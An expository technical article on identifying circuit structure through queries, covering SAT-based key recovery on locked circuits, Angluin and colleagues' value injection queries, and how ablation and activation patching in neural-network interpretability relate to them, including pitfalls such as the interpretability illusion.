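By analogy, a researcher studying a component could write her explanation class as one program whose unknown settings take the place of the key, and use the component as the chip. The solver would then read the candidate explanations but not the component's weights. To use the weights as well, she could have the solver compare the component directly with an explanation, as in the equivalence check.

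On the circuit c432-SL320, eleven queries chosen by a solver identified the 32-bit key exactly, while eleven random queries left about 9,500 possible keys (13.22 bits). The table includes this circuit and four others with 32-bit keys.

| Circuit | Number of chosen queries | Bits left after the chosen queries | Bits left after as many random queries | Bits left after 100 random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
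| c432-SL320 | 11 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 1.00 |
| c1355-RN320 | 12 | 5.46 | 10.60 | 1.00 |
| c5315-BS320 | 10 | 24.44 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| c880-BS320 | 12 | 19.61 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| c1908-BS320 | 1 | 31.91 | 32.00 | 32.00 |

On all thirteen circuits in the comparison, chosen queries left no more bits unresolved than the same number of random ones. But random queries take almost no effort, and on c1355-RN320 a hundred of them did better than twelve chosen ones. When random inputs separate the candidates reasonably often, running more of them may be the better use of a researcher's time.

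On the last three circuits, the key changes the output on so few inputs that a hundred random queries revealed nothing about it. Someone who saw only those answers couldn't tell whether the key had no effect or a rare one. For c5315-BS320, the solver proved after ten queries that the remaining 24.44 bits of the key make no difference to the function, so only 7.56 bits affect it.

The ten queries for c5315-BS320 took three seconds of solver time in total, and the twelve for c880-BS320 took six minutes. For c1908-BS320, the solver needed thirty-five minutes to find one query, which removed less than a tenth of a bit. Thornton points out that the solver tends to be slow in the same cases where it helps, because a design that makes distinguishing inputs rare also makes them hard for a solver to find.

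## What setting internal values adds

No solver can find an input that distinguishes the two XOR designs, because they agree on all four inputs. Setting their internal values distinguishes them in one experiment. With u set to 1 and v to 0, Design 1 outputs 0 because its last gate is AND, and Design 2 outputs 1 because its last gate is OR.

### Value injection queries

Angluin, Aspnes, Chen and Wu defined experiments of this kind in *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006). They treat a circuit as a set of wires, each carrying an input or the output of one gate. In a *value injection query*, the researcher sets a value for each wire or leaves it free, then reads only the circuit's output. A fixed wire keeps its value whatever its gate computes, while free wires behave as usual. An ordinary query is the special case that fixes only the inputs. The idea came from genetics, where biologists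 can switch a gene off or make it overactive and see what changes.

Each XOR design has four wires besides the output, and each can be 0, 1 or free, so there are 3^4 = 81 experiments. A researcher who knows how the wires of Design 1 connect, but not what its gates compute, needs only twelve of them:

1. She fixes u and v in all four combinations. The output is 1 only when both are 1, so the last gate is AND.
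2. She fixes v at 1. AND(u, 1) equals u, so the output now shows u. Setting a and b to 00, 01, 10 and 11 gives 0, 1, 1, 1, so u is OR(a, b).
3. She fixes u at 1, which makes the output show v. The same four settings give 1, 1, 1, 0, so v is NAND(a, b).

In the second step, she used a *test path* for u. A test path is a chain of free wires from the wire under study to the output, with the other inputs to the chain fixed. She chose v = 1 because v = 0 would have held the output at 0 whatever the value of u.

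In a circuit without randomness, if any experiment shows that a wire matters, some test path shows it too. Suppose changing wire a changes the output while wires u and v are both free. The researcher can make the change in two steps, first setting u to the value it would take after the change, then doing the same for v. At least one step must change the output, and she can repeat that step with the other wire fixed. Repeating this process removes branches until a single chain of free wires remains.

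### Finding the wiring

The researcher usually doesn't know which wires feed which gates. *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) gives a method that finds the connections by working backwards from the output. Let n be the number of wires, s the number of values a wire can take, and k the largest number of inputs to any gate.

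1. The researcher starts with the output wire, which is its own test path.
2. She takes a wire w with a known test path and looks for sets of at most k wires that settle the output once she fixes them, whatever values she gives to up to k others. The wires that belong to every such set are the inputs of w that matter on this path.
3. For each of these inputs, she looks for a setting of the others at which changing it changes the output. This extends the test path back by one wire.
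4. When no path leads to anything new, she uses the paths to read off what every gate computes.

The method works when the circuit is *transitively reduced*, meaning that no wire feeds both a gate and another gate downstream of it. Extending a path is then safe because none of w's inputs is already fixed as part of the path. The method needs at most on the order of n^(2k+1) × s^(2k+2) queries, regardless of the circuit's depth. For 100 yes/no wires and two-input gates, that is roughly 6 × 10^11 queries, far fewer than the 5 × 10^47 possible experiments but still too many to run on most systems.

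### Which circuits researchers can learn

The 2006 paper allows shortcuts between wires and limits the circuit's depth instead. Its main results are as follows.

| Depth | Inputs per gate | Kinds of gate | Learning from value injection queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | At most a constant | Any | Polynomial time |
| Constant | Any number | AND, OR, NOT | Polynomial time |
| Any | Any number | AND, OR | Needs exponentially many experiments |
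| Any | 2 | AND, OR | NP-hard |
| Constant | Any number | AND, OR and at most one gate that needs two inputs on | NP-hard |

The first row includes circuits that compute every Boolean formula of polynomial size. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn these formulas from ordinary queries. An encryption scheme can protect its key from someone who chooses the messages, but it isn't designed to protect it from someone who overwrites internal values during decryption.

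Depth matters because a longer test path can have more wires beside it that the researcher must fix. With two-input gates and a depth of 10, a path has at most ten such wires, which can be set in at most 1,024 ways. At a depth of 500, there could be 2^500 ways. The researcher doesn't know in advance which wires lie beside the path, but a single list of experiments can cover every possibility and still be of polynomial size when the depth is logarithmic.

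*Learning a circuit by injecting values* also considers a stronger equivalence query, which returns an experiment whose result the proposed circuit gets wrong. These queries remove the depth limit for circuits with a constant number of inputs per gate, and for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. Nobody can answer these queries for a trained network, but random experiments can replace them if an approximately correct circuit is good enough.

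Learning a circuit is harder when its wires can carry many values. Ten wires with 1,000 possible values each have 10^30 settings, so logarithmic depth is no longer enough. Angluin and colleagues describe a circuit that shows why. With illustrative numbers, ten wires each carry the name of one of 1,000 people, and a hidden starting value passes through 45 gates, one for each pair of wires. Each gate lets the value through only if the two people named know each other. A researcher can learn the last gate by forcing the wires that feed it, but an earlier gate's result must still pass every later check before it shows at the output. To learn the starting value, she must therefore find ten people who all know one another. A fast general method for learning these circuits would thus give a surprisingly fast method for the *clique problem*, which asks for a group of a given size in which everyone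 is connected to everyone else.

Restricting the shortcuts avoids this obstacle. Let the count for a wire w be the number of wires that lead to w and also feed something downstream of w. If no wire has a count above b, then (ns)^O(k+b) queries are enough. For transitively reduced circuits, where b is 0, the bound is (ns)^O(k). The 2008 paper extends the method to wires that carry any number between 0 and 1, and the learned circuit is then approximately right on every experiment. This extension requires that each gate limit how much it magnifies small differences, that the depth be logarithmic, and that k and b be constants.

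A transformer violates nearly all these conditions. One of its neurons can have thousands of inputs. Each layer also adds its output to a running total that every later layer reads, so almost every component has shortcuts around it. The theorems show that setting internal values can make an intractable problem tractable, but they give no useful query count for a language model.

### A signal split between two wires

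Test paths are less reliable when gates behave randomly. *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2009) describes a circuit in which a wire feeds two copies of itself to a gate that outputs 1 with a probability equal to their average. Changing the wire from 0 to 1 raises that probability from 0 to 1. A test path has to fix one of the copies, so the probability changes by only 1/2. With ten such stages in a row, the change along a test path is 1/1,024, and detecting a difference that small takes on the order of a million repetitions.

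For circuits whose wires carry only 0 or 1, there is a limit to this weakening. If the depth is logarithmic and each gate has a constant number of inputs, the difference along some test path stays large enough for a polynomial-time method to learn the circuit approximately. With three or more values, test paths can fail completely. Angluin and colleagues construct an example with four values, which we can write as pairs of bits:

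1. If the message is 0, the first gate outputs 00 or 11, each with probability 1/2. If the message is 1, it outputs 01 or 10.
2. One wire carries the first bit and another carries the second.
3. The last gate outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

When no wire is fixed, the output always equals the message. But a test path has to fix one of the two bit-carrying wires, and the bit on the other wire is a fair coin toss whatever the message is. The output is then also a fair coin toss, so no test path gives any information about the message.

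*Function injection queries* fix this by letting the researcher transform a wire's value instead of replacing it. On the wire that carries the pair, she can change 10 to 01 and 11 to 00. The first bit is then always 0 and the second records whether the original bits differed, so a path through the second bit shows the message perfectly.

A language model with fixed weights isn't random, but its activations vary from prompt to prompt. By analogy, a researcher who fixes one unit at a time and averages over many prompts could miss a signal that two units carry only in combination.

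### Designs that no injection can separate

A researcher can't distinguish some designs even with the full set of value injection queries. Suppose the French-and-number detector has an internal signal u and computes its output as AND(u, n), where n is on if the text contains a number. One explanation is that u is on for every French text, and another is that u is on only for French texts that contain a number. If the researcher sets n to 1, the two versions of u are equal. If she sets n to 0, the output is 0 regardless of u. If she sets u, she overwrites the only difference between the explanations.

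When n is 0, u can't affect the output, so four different gates for u fit every possible experiment. In one of them, u ignores n completely, so the researcher can't tell whether a connection from n to u exists. Experiments can establish some other connections. Angluin and colleagues call a connection *discoverable* if it starts a test path in an experiment that leaves as few wires free as possible, and they prove that every circuit with the same behaviour contains every discoverable connection. In the detector, the connection from the French property to u is discoverable, because it controls the output when n is 1.

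Observing u would settle the question quickly. On a French text without a number, u is on under the first explanation and off under the second, and one more observation distinguishes all four gates. Observing internal values therefore gives different evidence from setting them. Observation can reveal an unused copy of a signal, even though forcing that copy's value has no effect. It can also reveal the connection from n to u, which can't be detected from the output.

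The definition also takes the wires and their values as given. Suppose Design 1 computed NOR instead of OR for u and inverted u in the last gate. Fixing u and v at 1 would then give an output of 0 instead of 1, so value injection would treat a change in how u is encoded as a different design. For a neural network, the researcher must therefore choose a decoder before running the experiment.

### Ablation and patching

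Interpretability researchers run value injection queries under other names. In *zero ablation*, they fix some activations at 0, and in *mean ablation* they fix them at their average. In *resampling*, they fix them at values from another prompt. In *activation patching*, they choose the prompt that supplies the values, usually one that would change the answer in a predictable way. These experiments differ from the theory in that the output is a real number and researchers try only a few of the possible values.

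The choice of value can determine the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* started from a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a large language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Its author, Yavuz, asked how much such a demonstration proves about the neurons. He used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models so that he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

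In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for each of ten countries. Yavuz picked 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect and measured the margin, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong options. Zero ablation of the group cut the margin by 27 percent, while removing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions, and removing the same group cut the margin by 24 percent on ten new ones.

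The zero-ablation result fits two explanations. The neurons might carry information about the particular capital, or they might supply a constant that the model relies on. Resampling, which replaces the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, can separate the two. It changed the margin by about 1 percent at most, which favours the constant. The neurons have nearly the same values on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. Comparing the group with random neurons can't separate the explanations, because both predict that the chosen neurons matter more.

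The subsets also show that some explanations need few experiments. The effect of removing several neurons in this group was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. A researcher who knew that in advance could have predicted all 4,096 results from thirteen readings, one with the model intact and one with each neuron removed on its own.

### Disjoint groups that do the same job

Each question in Yavuz's second experiment took two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", the model must first identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, copied the values of 12 neurons from that run, and inserted them while the model answered the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the model then scored the intermediate name (Simba) above the correct answer (Scar).

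| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions that the 12 chosen neurons flip | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Questions that 12 random neurons flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

For most of the flipped questions in two of the three models, two groups with no neuron in common can each produce the shift. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had a small margin, but only 4 of the 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. It is still plausible, because almost any push can flip the answer when the margin is small.

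Patching lowered the margin even when Yavuz inserted values from an unrelated two-step question, typically by 85 to 92 percent. Values from the matching first step lowered it by 152 to 189 percent, enough to reverse the preference. About half of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate name, although the two kinds of prompt also differ in other ways. The results cover small models, and every count of alternatives is relative to the 12 neurons selected, so the full models could contain more.

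Other choices also affect the results of such experiments. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways that ablation experiments commonly differ and tests these variations on three published circuits. Two of the circuits, including the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2, reproduced the model's behaviour much less well than originally reported. A circuit's score therefore means little without the details of the intervention.

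### Patching in both directions

The direction of a patch also matters. Suppose an output is on when either of two units is on, and both are on. Turning off one unit at a time changes nothing, so the researcher may conclude that neither matters. If she starts from a run in which both are off and turns on one at a time, each switches the output on. The reverse is true of an AND gate, where turning off either unit switches the output off, but turning on only one has no effect.

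*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, part of the "Which Circuit is it?" series, set values both inside and outside the candidate subcircuits of a small XOR network. Ordinary values favoured subcircuit 34 only slightly over subcircuit 44, and extreme values helped less. Most candidates passed after extreme values were forced on neurons inside the subcircuits, probably because the activation function flattens out at extreme inputs and hides the candidates' differences. Forcing extreme values on neurons outside made every candidate fail, because the neurons that the subcircuits left out could still affect the answer.

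The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the rest of the network as each subcircuit's surroundings and swaps values between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on whether they could restore the right answer and whether disturbing them destroyed it. Applying the same two tests to the surroundings revealed differences between the candidates. Subcircuit 34 scored best on both because its surroundings did least to restore or destroy the answer on their own.

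That result selects a set of neurons but not the connections among them. Several versions of subcircuit 34 that keep the same neurons but drop different connections received identical scores. This is probably a limit of the method, because a patch that sets every neuron in a subcircuit overrides whatever the connections between them would have computed.

### How many queries an intervention can save

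Yang (2026), in *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks*, proves a precise gap between watching and intervening. The unknown there is which of two given distributions supplies a network's training inputs, so the result applies to circuits only by analogy. The distributions differ in how r inputs, with r at least 3, vary together around a cycle, and ε measures the strength of that pattern.

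A researcher who only watches training, reading the loss with noise at any times she likes, needs on the order of 1/ε^(2r) readings to tell the two distributions apart. A researcher who can restart training from slightly altered weights and read one noisy number from the gradient there needs only on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 and r = 3, that is about a hundred readings instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The weights must be altered because these gradient readings are the same for both distributions at the original starting weights.

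The comparison is less favourable to interventions than it looks, because the second researcher also reads the gradient instead of the loss. Yang also shows that someone who can inspect the training inputs directly needs only on the order of 1/ε² of them, with no intervention. The large saving is relative to a passive observer whose measurements are particularly uninformative.

### Values that never occur naturally

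The main objection to these experiments is that they can put a network into a state that no input produces, and its behavior in that state may be no evidence of how it normally works. This objection doesn't apply to the single experiment that separates the XOR designs, because the combination u = 1, v = 0 occurs in Design 1 on the input 11 and in Design 2 on the input 10.

Setting internal values can put a circuit in a state it never reaches in ordinary use. In Design 1, u and v are never both 0, so the last gate could be AND or a gate that outputs 1 whenever u and v are equal, and the circuit would still compute XOR on every input. Setting both to 0 shows which of the two gates it is. That helps a researcher who wants to know what the gate computes or plans to edit the circuit, but it is irrelevant to predicting the circuit's output in ordinary use.

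Taking injected values from real runs is the usual remedy, and it worked for Yavuz's capital questions. But it ensures only that each value occurs naturally, not that the values occur together. On the input 11, Design 1 has u = 1 and v = 0. Replacing u with its value from the input 00 gives u = 0 and v = 0, a combination that no input produces. Copying both u and v from the same run would avoid this, but the output would then be the one that run's input already produces. Learning more than ordinary queries can show therefore requires some combinations that don't occur naturally.

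Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a less obvious form of the problem in 2023. Researchers often patch a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of many neurons, instead of individual neurons. For example, a network might have an input x that is 0 or 1 and three hidden units, r, d and m. Units r and d both copy x, unit m is always 0, and the output is r + 2m. The output therefore equals x and doesn't depend on d.

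Suppose a researcher patches the direction along which d and m increase together. The sum d + m is 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1. To set the sum to 1 in a run on x = 0, she raises d and m by 0.5 each, and the output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. The patch changes the output exactly as it would if the network sent x through d + m, but x reaches the output only through r. The direction tracks the input because of d, and patching it changes the output because of m, a *dormant pathway*.

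Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that sensible explanations can also meet the formal definition of this illusion, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the cases that Makelov, Lange and Nanda had found in practice to how those three had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply makes it doubtful that the illusion is as common as the original paper suggested, but the patch in the three-unit network is still misleading. There, copying only d or only m from another run changes nothing, while copying r changes the output fully. A researcher could still use the mixed direction to steer the network, since it does control the output, but her explanation of how x normally reaches the output would be wrong.
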